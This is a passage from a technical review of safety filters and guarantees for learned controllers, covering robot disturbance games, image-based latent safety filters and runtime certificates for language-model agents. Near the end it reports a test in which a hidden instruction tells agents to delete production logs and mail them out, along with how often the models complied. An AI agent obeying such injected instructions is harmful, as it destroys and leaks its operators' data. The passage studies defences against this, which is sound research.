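| Žikelić and colleagues | All starting states | Known equations and noise | Success with probability p, below 1 |
| Yang and colleagues; Clement and colleagues | All states in the verified set | A model, often learned | No failure |
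| Kong and colleagues, with sampling | All but a small share, location unknown | Known equations and noise | Success with probability p, if the rest also passes |
| SafeAdapt | All listed states | The original task | No unsafe action |
| Failure-free runs | States like those tested | The system tested | Failure rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence |

Only the method in the last row can cover a real machine without a model of it. Yang and colleagues fitted networks to the nonlinear dynamics, verified the policy on those networks, and acknowledge the mismatch with real robots. If the fitted model's error has a known limit, a verifier can add that limit as a margin. But if engineers estimate the limit from data, the proof again depends on sampling.

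A test of a one-tenth-scale car shows the gap between a model and the system it describes. Clement and colleagues verified a backup controller and used the result as a safety filter. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the car crashed every time without the filter and never with it. The backup controller alone crashed in four of the five. Their theorem rules out crashes from inside the verified set if the model is right, so either those runs began outside the set or the simulation differed from the model. The model assumes that the width of the free corridor stays constant. The designers had also added emergency braking for when the car was about to leave the set. With the filter, the real car later passed six obstacles on an unfamiliar track. These results are encouraging, but the five simulated runs without a crash rule out only failure rates above 45%.

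Conditions can also change after the proof. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, work out how much of a supermartingale certificate survives when the dynamics change in a known region, in a way nobody has modelled. If m is the lowest value of W in that region, the agent ever enters it with probability at most 1/m. Counting every entry as a failure leaves a guaranteed success probability of

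min(p, 1 − 1/m).

In their example, a warehouse robot has a certified 88% chance of getting from one room to the next. If something unknown happens in a nearby room, the certified chance falls to 70%. Calculating this lower figure takes about a thousandth of the computing time of a new certificate. In the corridor with the pit, an unknown spill where W is 25 would raise the bound on the probability of failure from 0.8% to 4%, and a spill where W is 5 would raise it to 20%. Worn brakes, by contrast, change a car's dynamics everywhere, including in its starting states, where W is at most 1, so no guarantee remains.

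## Worst-case disturbances and safety margins

If engineers know how far a machine may differ from its model, they can add a fixed safety margin, such as an extra 10 m in front of the wall. Alternatively, they can compute the worst effect a disturbance within a stated bound could have and plan for that.

Suppose the car's braking limit may drop from 5 to 4 m/s². At the lower limit, a car moving at speed v needs v²/8 to stop instead of v²/10, an extra distance of v²/40. The last column of the table shows what happens at 4 m/s² if the car starts braking 10 m earlier than it would need to at 5 m/s².

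| Speed | Stopping distance at 5 m/s² | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Extra distance | Result with a 10 m buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 12.5 m | 2.5 m | Stops 7.5 m short of the wall |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | 10 m | Stops at the wall |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 112.5 m | 22.5 m | Hits the wall at 10 m/s |

The constant 10 m buffer is right only at 20 m/s. A 22.5 m buffer would cover every speed up to 30 m/s, but at 10 m/s the car would brake 20 m too early. If the designer adds the buffer to the failure set, even 10 m prevents the car from reaching a goal of stopping within 3 m of the wall. A car that plans for the computed worst case can still reach that goal, because the rule v²/8 ≤ d lets it come closer as it slows down. At 3 m from the wall, the rule allows speeds up to 4.9 m/s.

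Fixed buffers suit errors that are the same in every state. A position sensor that is off by up to 1 m needs 1 m of extra room at any speed, whereas brakes that respond half a second late need 5 m at 10 m/s and 15 m at 30 m/s. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues note in *Gameplay Filters* (2024) that designers can account for moderate errors in the robot's estimate of its own state by enlarging both the failure set and the disturbance bound.

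### The controller and its opponent

The car's worst case is easy to find because weaker brakes are always worse. A push on a walking robot can come from any direction, and the most dangerous one depends on the robot's stance at that moment. The safety value for the game between controller and disturbance is

V(s) = max{ g(s), min over a of max over d of V(s′) },

where d is the disturbance and the next state s′ depends on both a and d. The opponent picks d after seeing the action. Suppose a robot on a narrow ledge stays upright only if it leans into the next push. If it leans first, the opponent pushes from the other side and it falls. Swapping the minimum and the maximum would let the robot see the push before it leans, so the equation would wrongly class the state as safe. The joint value function of Rao and colleagues gives the disturbance the same advantage.

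*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) replaced the grid with three networks: a controller, an opponent and a critic that estimates the safety value with Fisac's discount. In simulation, the opponent tries to cause a failure by disturbing the system within a set bound, and the controller tries to prevent one. The opponent gets several updates for each controller update, so the controller trains against an opponent that has adapted to it. The method also keeps a leaderboard of earlier controllers and opponents. Each run draws its opponent from this leaderboard, favoring those with the most wins, which stops the controller from specializing against a single attack.

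The common alternative, domain randomization, trains the controller under random disturbances, which rarely include the worst one. If a push has six components and the dangerous pushes lie in one particular tenth of each component's range, a random push has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous.

*ISAACS* uses a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the exact worst case on a grid of 91 million points. The car had to stay on a straight road and avoid obstacles while disturbances altered its position, speed and steering. Controllers trained without disturbances or with random ones quickly became unsafe as the allowed disturbance grew. The controller trained against the strongest opponent was about as robust as the grid solution. But against the exact worst disturbance, this controller failed from 10.4% of the states that are truly safe.

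In 12% of the states where the controller fails in the true worst case, it survived a simulated run against the learned opponent. A filter that relies on such runs would wrongly classify those states as safe.

### Checking every disturbance at once

For a stronger guarantee, Hsu and colleagues left the learned opponent out of the final check. Their filter simulates the path the car would follow under the proposed action and then the learned fallback, with no disturbance. It adds a simple controller that steers the car back towards this path. The filter then computes a region around each point on the path that contains every state the allowed disturbances could push the car into. It accepts the action only if none of these regions overlaps the failure set.

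The team proved that, after an accepted action, the car stays safe for at least as many steps as the filter looked ahead, under every disturbance within the bound. The guarantee holds indefinitely if the last region lies inside a set where a known controller can keep the car safe.

They tested three filters against the exact worst disturbance, from 395 starting states where the task policy alone would have failed:

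| Filter | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Sign of the critic's value | 94% |
| Simulation against the learned opponent | 99% |
| All disturbances, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

The learned fallback could survive from every starting state, so the test measures whether the filter intervenes in time, not whether the fallback is good enough. The first filter also had no failures when the team added a fixed margin, requiring the critic's value to clear zero by 0.05. But finding such a margin takes trial and error, which is hard before a robot is in use. The proven filter also includes a margin. It approximates the car's motion with linear equations, and the team widened the disturbance bound by 5% to cover the resulting error.

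Checking every disturbance makes the filter overly cautious, because the regions grow with each step and soon include states the car would never reach. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this filter overrode the task policy five times as often as the least restrictive filter would have.

### Playing out the match before each action

The gameplay filter avoids these growing regions by simulating a single match. The robot takes the proposed action and then follows its fallback, while the learned opponent attacks throughout. The filter accepts the action if the robot reaches a stable stance without falling. The idea is that a fallback that withstands the worst-case opponent also withstands every other one.

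Because the method has to simulate only one run, it can handle all 36 state variables of a four-legged robot. Nguyen's team built filters for two such robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2. The operational design domain was flat ground with forces of up to 50 N anywhere on the torso, and the team counted it as a fall if any part of the robot other than a foot touched the ground. An external computer simulated three seconds of play about 3.5 times a second.

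In the physical tests, people pulled the S40 with a rope as it walked to a goal. It also crossed uneven ground with a slope and foam mounds, which the training had not included.

| S40 policy | Pulls: runs without a fall | Pulls withstood | Uneven ground: runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |
| With critic filter | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
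| With gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |

In the gameplay filter's three failed runs, the pulling force peaked at 52.7 N or more. With the critic filter, the robot fell in a run where the force peaked at only 40 N. The gameplay filter also slowed the robot, with successful runs over uneven ground taking 41 seconds on average, compared with 16 without a filter. People can't pull a rope the same way twice, so the team warns against drawing conclusions from small differences. On the Go2, for example, the gameplay filter prevented a fall in eight of ten runs and the manufacturer's walking controller in seven.

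Training against an opponent also made the fallback better at withstanding force. The S40's learned safety policy withstood pulls of at least 100 N in all four directions tested, whereas a policy trained with random forces withstood 43 to 72 N.

The filter also has to check for the right outcome. Even when the simulated match lasted only ten steps, the filter prevented every fall in the team's simulations, because it rejected any action that would leave the robot unable to reach a stable stance within those steps. A version that only checked for falls during the ten steps performed worse than no filter at all.

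*Winning a Won Game* (2026) extends the game to a complete task, in which a Go2 robot must jump across a 25 cm gap while a trained opponent applies up to 30 N of force in simulation. A filter that only prevented falls rarely let the robot jump. A reach-avoid filter often got it across but left it vulnerable when it landed. A third filter, which also required the robot to stay safe after landing, had a much higher success rate than the other two in 1,000 simulated runs of each.

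### An opponent worse than the worst

Nguyen's team then trained a new opponent to defeat each finished system, with the same limits on the forces. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated games that the robot survived. Each column is for an opponent trained against a different system.

| System | Fallback's opponent | Critic filter's opponent | Gameplay filter's opponent | Random forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
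| Task policy alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Fallback alone | 37% | 44% | 17% | 88% |
| Critic filter | 37% | 44% | 10% | 86% |
| Gameplay filter | 42% | 45% | 3% | 84% |

The gameplay filter failed in 97% of games against an opponent trained to defeat it, so the opponent that the filter itself simulates was far from the worst case. Some of the starting states may have been impossible to survive, since nobody can compute the safe set for 36 variables. But the fallback alone survived 17% of games from the same states, so the filter lost some games that the robot could have won. Even an opponent trained to defeat a filter can be far from the worst case. The critic filter survived 44% of games against the opponent trained to defeat it but only 10% against the one trained to defeat the gameplay filter, and tests with random forces would not have revealed either filter's weaknesses.

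If a simulated match ends in a fall and the simulator is accurate, some allowed disturbance would make the robot fall unless the filter intervenes. Surviving the match doesn't prove that the robot is safe, because another opponent might still make it fall. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their filter should not be solely responsible for a system where a failure would be catastrophic.

Better training can narrow this gap. When two networks train against each other, each may keep adjusting to the other's last change without either converging. *MAGICS* (2024) presents a method that accounts for these adjustments and provably converges to a local solution. Wu and colleagues used it to train the fallbacks in their robot game. A local solution is optimal only among similar policies, so a very different attack may still succeed.

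### When no policy can win

A wider disturbance bound shrinks the agent's safe set. If the car's sensors can detect a wall 80 m ahead, its speed must not exceed √(2·b·80), where b is the lowest maximum deceleration it has to allow for, in m/s². That limit is about 28 m/s for b = 5, 18 m/s for b = 2, 13 m/s for b = 1, and zero for b = 0.

If the safe set no longer contains all the required starting states, training can fail. Suppose the car always starts at 20 m/s, and the possible conditions include a dry road and frictionless ice. On the ice, the car hits the wall at 20 m/s whatever it does. A policy that brakes on the dry road therefore has the same worst case as one that never brakes, so worst-case training does not favor the policy that brakes.

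So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, propose to find the largest set of conditions that a policy can survive and to require safety only there. They describe each condition by a parameter θ, which can set the starting state, the physics and the failure set, and stays fixed during a run. The task is to

maximize the size of Θ′ subject to: some policy avoids failure for every θ in Θ′.

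For the car at 20 m/s and 45 m from the wall, Θ′ would contain every braking limit from 4.44 m/s² upwards. In this formulation, the policy may use θ to choose an action, so it can take into account how slippery the road is. That makes the problem easier than the game in *ISAACS*, where the disturbance is unknown and can change at every step.

### Learning from successes that count and failures that may not

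Feasibility-guided exploration has to learn which conditions are survivable while the policy is still improving. If the physics is deterministic, one safe run proves that a condition is survivable, but a crash doesn't prove that it isn't, because a better policy might have avoided the crash. Only the "survivable" labels are therefore reliable.

The method keeps a list of every condition that some policy has survived during training. It trains a classifier on a mixture of this list, with every entry labelled safe, and recent runs, labelled by their outcomes. With a share α of the data from the list, the ideal output for θ is

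q(θ) = [αD(θ) + (1 − α)p(θ)ρ(θ)] / [αD(θ) + (1 − α)ρ(θ)],

where D(θ) and ρ(θ) measure how often θ appears in the list and in recent runs, and p(θ) is the current policy's chance of surviving it. An impossible condition is never on the list and never ends safely, so its output is zero. If the policy once survived a condition but now always fails there, the output with α = 0.5 and equal frequencies is still 0.5, which just meets the threshold for "survivable". The classifier thus remembers successes that the policy has forgotten.

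In theory the classifier never accepts a condition that no policy could survive, but in practice a network generalizes between neighbouring conditions, so it can make mistakes near the boundary. It also rejects survivable conditions that no policy has yet survived, so the method directs its exploration toward rejected conditions. In the experiments, 88% of training runs started from conditions the classifier rejected. Another 10% repeated survivable conditions on which the policy had done badly, and 2% came from the original distribution.

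The store of earlier difficult conditions, like the leaderboard in *ISAACS*, keeps training stable. In a simple game where one player picks π to raise the product πθ and the other picks θ to lower it, players who follow their gradients never settle at the solution, π = θ = 0. Training against the average of all past opponents converges in such simple games, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

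In one simulation, a one-legged hopper starts at different points above two platforms. If it starts over the gap between them, it needs an acrobatic recovery to survive. Once the hopper could stay safe on the platforms, the exploration method stopped training there and used a third of its runs on starts over the gap. It eventually learned to survive those starts, which a leading earlier method never did.

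Across the main tasks, the new method covered over 50% more of the hard conditions than the best earlier method. A condition counted as hard if domain randomization never survived it but at least one other method did. This measure excludes survivable conditions that every method missed, so a method can score near 100% without covering every survivable condition.

One baseline in the comparison was a version of worst-case training in which an opponent picks the condition. It came second on hard conditions in three of the five tasks, but in every task it lost more of the easy conditions than any other method, which So and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Their own method's labels become unreliable if the physics involves chance, because a safe run may have been lucky.

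### Who chooses the bound

Nguyen and colleagues argue that worst-case bounds are the right standard where people could get hurt. They point out that engineers certify a lift for all loads up to 300 kg, not 95% of them, and that the public can hold them to that promise. They also reject the charge that worst-case design is too cautious. In their view, if a robot guards against events nobody cares about, its bound is wrong, and its designers should remove those events from the operational design domain. Each time the gameplay filter intervenes, it records the fall it predicted, so designers can decide whether they wanted the robot to avoid it.

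The lift's load limit can be enforced, because a sensor can weigh the load and stop the lift from moving if it is too heavy, but nobody can stop a gust of wind that exceeds the limit. The 50 N limit for the walking robots was a choice, and people in the tests pulled harder. A higher limit would cover those pulls, but one that also covers extremely unlikely pulls may leave the robot unable to walk. A limit on the probability of failure lets the designer accept failure in a few nearly impossible cases to get better performance in ordinary ones.

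However, the designer also has to guess when setting a probability. If a designer assumes that 1% of roads are slippery and winter raises the share to 10%, a policy that crashes only on slippery roads will crash ten times as often as planned. Such figures are hard to estimate for rare catastrophes because there is little data. The robot tests also support worst-case training, since the S40 crossed ground outside its design domain without falling.

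A worst-case guarantee also limits the probability of failure. If a policy is safe under every condition within a bound, its probability of failure is at most the probability that conditions leave the bound. Suppose one road in 1,000 allows less than 4 m/s² of braking and one in 10,000 allows less than 2 m/s². A policy that is safe down to 4 m/s² then has a collision probability of at most 0.1% and needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. A policy that is safe down to 2 m/s² lowers that limit to 0.01% but needs 100 m. Choosing a bound therefore also means choosing an acceptable risk, and stating the bound with the probability of leaving it makes that choice clear. For a learned policy, the designer must add the probability that it fails inside the bound. Games against specially trained opponents show that this probability can be large.

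The bound can change with conditions. A car that detects rain can plan for weaker braking only while the road is wet. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) tests whether a safety filter for a four-legged robot can adapt to slippery and uneven ground in this way. Adapting lets the robot move faster in good conditions, but its safety then depends on detecting worse conditions before it needs the extra distance.

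## Forbidden regions that must be learned from images or text

Every guarantee so far assumes that someone can write the failure set as a formula and that the agent can measure its own state. Neither assumption holds for a robot arm that must not spill an open bag of candy. Its cameras don't show where the candy lies inside the bag, and nobody has a usable formula for how a soft bag deforms. Similarly, a shopping program that must not make a wrong purchase receives only the text of web pages. Such systems have to learn the failure set, the state or both from examples, and proofs about the original problem don't cover errors in what they learn.

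### A safety value inside a learned model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute a safety value from camera images. They first train a world model, in which an encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state z′ after an action. They then train a classifier on labeled images to output a positive number g(z) for failures and a negative one otherwise. Finally, they run reinforcement learning inside the world model, using Fisac's discounted equation with z in place of s, to learn a safety value and a fallback policy without any further spills. The resulting latent safety filter uses the world model to predict the result of each proposed action. On the real arm, it switched to the fallback when the predicted safety value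 was −0.3 or higher.

The classifier alone would react too late. In one simulated task, an arm must lift a green block from between two red ones. It may push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the final image, at step 28, whereas the safety value flagged step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. Over 50 test runs, the filter cut violations from 36% to 20% and raised successes from 64% to 80%. A risk critic like the one in *Recovery RL* allowed violations in 28% of runs with a threshold of 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced violations to 22%, but the arm left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

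For the physical test, the team recorded 1,300 runs with an open bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations of spills, and labeled the images by hand. A task policy that lifted the bag by its closed end spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. The filter also worked on bags of other colors, but it failed on two of three kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognized the new bags but the world model mispredicted their motion.

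This filter's failure set is fixed during training. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets a user specify the failure set at run time with an example image. *Safe Manipulation via Task-Relevant Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Bajcsy and Kroemer) uses the language model GPT-4o to select which objects on a cluttered table an arm may touch. GPT-4o put mugs off limits in at least 98.5% of trials, but it put a plant pot off limits in 73% and allowed gentle contact in the rest. Any guarantee about the arm's motion would apply only to the failure set GPT-4o selected.

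### One filter for several robots

The same hand movement can be safe for one robot and drive another robot's elbow into an obstacle. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter for robots with different arms. A pretrained encoder turns images and depth measurements into a description of the scene. The filter represents each moving link separately, including its position and speed, and relates it to nearby parts of the scene. It scores every link and combines the scores into roughly the worst one, so it can handle arms with six or seven joints. The training simulator supplied the distance to the obstacle, so CrossSafe has no learned world model or failure classifier.

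The tests covered five simulated two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls. The task planner ignored an obstacle that the team had placed in its path. The team trained each filter on four of the robots and tested it on all five.

| Measure | No filter | Robots used in training | Robot left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |
| Runs that completed the task | 32.2% | 23.7% | 29.4% |

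The benefit for unfamiliar robots was uneven. The collision rate fell from 66.0% to 60.4% on the only robot with seven joints per arm, but rose from 51.6% to 56.0% on another. Even the lowest of these rates is far from meeting a hard constraint. One possible cause is the discount factor of 0.9. In the corridor that ended in a pit, that setting hid any failure seven or more steps away, or 0.28 seconds at CrossSafe's 25 steps a second. The filter also took 73 milliseconds per decision on the team's hardware, while each step lasts 40 milliseconds, so it would need to be faster to control a real robot at that rate.

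### What the encoder leaves out

A safety filter that relies on a latent state can't react to an obstacle missing from that state, even if the obstacle is clearly visible in the camera image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball in a maze containing a block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A filter that used the planner's latent state produced the same output for both scenes in every pair. The encoder had learned to predict the next latent state, and apparently it could do this without representing the block.

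The team also trained an encoder on the prediction task and safety labels together, and another on safety labels alone. They calibrated all three filters on dangerous actions held back from training, so that each would accept at most 2% of dangerous actions on average.

| Encoder's training | Dangerous actions accepted | Accepted when the block was the danger | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
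|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Prediction and safety | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Safety only | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters roughly met the 2% limit, but the first accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The limit is an average over all dangers, so a filter can meet it while missing many dangers of one kind. The limit also applies only to dangerous actions like those in the calibration data, which came from random pushes. A planner proposes different actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave that case to future work. In their tests with the planner, the safety-only encoder still cut the share of runs that ended in a contact from 48% to 7%.

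World models can also mispredict what happens next. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) detects unfamiliar situations by measuring how much the predictions of several networks differ, but here the predictions were similar and wrong, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. Their filter considers a wider range of latent states when recent errors are larger, and acts on the worst safety value in that range. In the example, it steered the car away in time.

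Their theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the prediction error exceeds this range in at most a fraction α + α_traj + r_T of steps. The first two terms are chosen tolerances, and r_T shrinks as the run gets longer. If α is 5% and the range adapts with a step size of 0.05, r_T alone is 20 percentage points after 100 steps. The theorem doesn't limit collisions, which could happen in the steps where the error exceeds the range. It also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and an unexpected slippery patch would violate that assumption.

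### Correcting an agent instead of blocking it

Agents built on language models act by writing text, such as a command or a click on a web page. Most of their safeguards classify each output and block the harmful ones. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that blocking can itself cause harm. If an agent is driving a car toward an obstacle, refusing to steer leads to a crash.

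They treat the agent's interaction with the world as a sequential decision problem. The state is the real situation, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The agent sees a text description of it, and the latent state is the language model's encoding of recent text and actions. An action is a complete piece of text, which the environment turns into a click or a steering command. The failure margin measures the outcome rather than the wording, so for a $50 budget it is the cart's total minus 50. The safety value then has the same definition as for a robot.

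ReGuard is a safety filter built by fine-tuning a language model with one billion parameters. Q-learning turns the model's scores for possible words into safety values. When an agent's proposed action has an unsafe value, ReGuard generates a replacement. The same filter works with different agents.

In the driving task, a car moves at constant speed and must pass two obstacles. ReGuard, using a reach-avoid value, reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it did all the steering, compared with 85.2% for a version given the true state and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no training on the task. As a filter for three other language models, ReGuard led to more successes than a classifier that blocked actions about to cause a collision. Adding a fallback to that classifier helped little, because the classifier detected danger too late. ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence,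 as it approved 44% of the actions from which its own fallback then failed to recover. The discounted reach-avoid equation gives conservative values, so the overconfidence probably comes from errors in the network.

In the shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, GPT-4o without special training also kept seven, and ReGuard's base model kept five, but eight carts are too few to rank the three.

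In the assistant task, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, whenever the driver's intended action looked unsafe. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs, and from 67.8% to 57.1% for a driver who followed only advice that seemed urgent. The prompt already contained the correct steering action, so the task tested ReGuard's timing and persuasiveness, not its ability to work out what to do. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and training ReGuard requires a simulator that reports real outcomes.

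### A ceiling that holds for any agent

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) obtains a guarantee by replacing the learned latent state with a few true-or-false facts. In its file-system test, the facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write files, has confirmation and has issued a destructive call. The actions are types of tool call, plus halting, which hands control to a person. The reach-avoid specification requires the agent to finish or halt within T calls without causing irreversible harm. The certificate covers only the harm, so an agent that halts immediately satisfies it.

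For each state and action, engineers list the possible next states, and logs of earlier runs show how often each one followed. Because the logs are finite, the method allows for every probability distribution whose total absolute difference from the logged frequencies is at most

β = √( (2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ) ).

Here n is the number of records used per state-action pair, k the number of possible next states, R the number of state-action pairs, and δ the accepted chance that any of these sets excludes the true distribution. With n = 1,000, k = 2, R = 100 and δ = 5%, β is about 0.13, so the worse outcome may be up to 6.4 percentage points more likely than in the logs. The designer must fix n before seeing the logs. If a pair has fewer than n records, the method allows every distribution over the listed next states.

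Let C(s, a) be the set of allowed distributions. The ceiling on the probability of harm within k further calls is

p_k(s) = max over permitted a of max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) p_{k−1}(s′),

with the value 1 after harm and 0 after halting. The first maximum assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action. The ceiling therefore holds, with confidence 1 − δ, for every agent that respects the filter, and a company can replace the language model without a new certificate. To build the filter, an algorithm forbids one action after another until the ceiling is low enough. This always succeeds eventually, because a filter that permits only halting has a ceiling of zero.

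Baheri and Wei tested the upper bound on risk in a grid world where they could calculate the true risk. From 12,000 logged runs, the method certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the test with 100 new datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the bound. The drawback of this caution was that the filter forbade about half of all state-action pairs.

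In the file-system test, the logs came from a careful scripted agent that never took either of the two routes to harm. A filter that relied on the logged frequencies certified zero risk, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The new filter prevented all harm and forbade only 4.2% of state-action pairs. The team then applied the same filter to three open-weight Qwen2.5 models. About a quarter of the runs contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The filter blocked forbidden calls and let the model retry, up to a limit.

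| Model size | Unsafe runs without, then with filter | Successful runs without, then with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| 3 billion | 78.7%, then 0% | 3.3%, then 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 20.7%, then 0% | 55.3%, then 55.3% |

The middle model often tried to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked this, the model went back to get confirmation and could then finish the task. Each row covers 150 runs, which is only enough to rule out failure rates above about 2%. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee if its assumptions hold.

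### Which guarantees survive

| Source of error | Calibrated latent filter | Runtime certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier makes mistakes | Average limit survives if the calibration labels are right, but the filter may refuse more safe actions | Covers harm only as the classifier reports it, if a classifier supplies the facts |
| State lacks a relevant fact | Average limit survives, but related dangers can pass more often | Lost, unless the fact's effect has a known limit |
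| Behavior outside the data | Lost | Survives for untried actions if the list of outcomes is complete |

The certificate assumes that the current facts and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. If earlier events can change those probabilities by a total of at most η, adding Tη/2 to the ceiling restores the guarantee. Even η = 0.01 adds five percentage points over ten calls. Baheri and Wei also tested the assumption on their logs. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven state-action pairs with enough data. Passing the test doesn't prove that the facts are sufficient, because the logs may not contain the events that would expose a gap.

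The list of outcomes must be complete too. If an agent can write a script that deletes files, but the engineers classify writing as harmless, the ceiling no longer holds. If a shopping certificate's facts cover only the budget and the user's confirmation, it doesn't protect against sending the order to the wrong address. A more capable agent may find such gaps more often, even though the theorem applies to every agent. Changes to the tools or their permissions require a new certificate.
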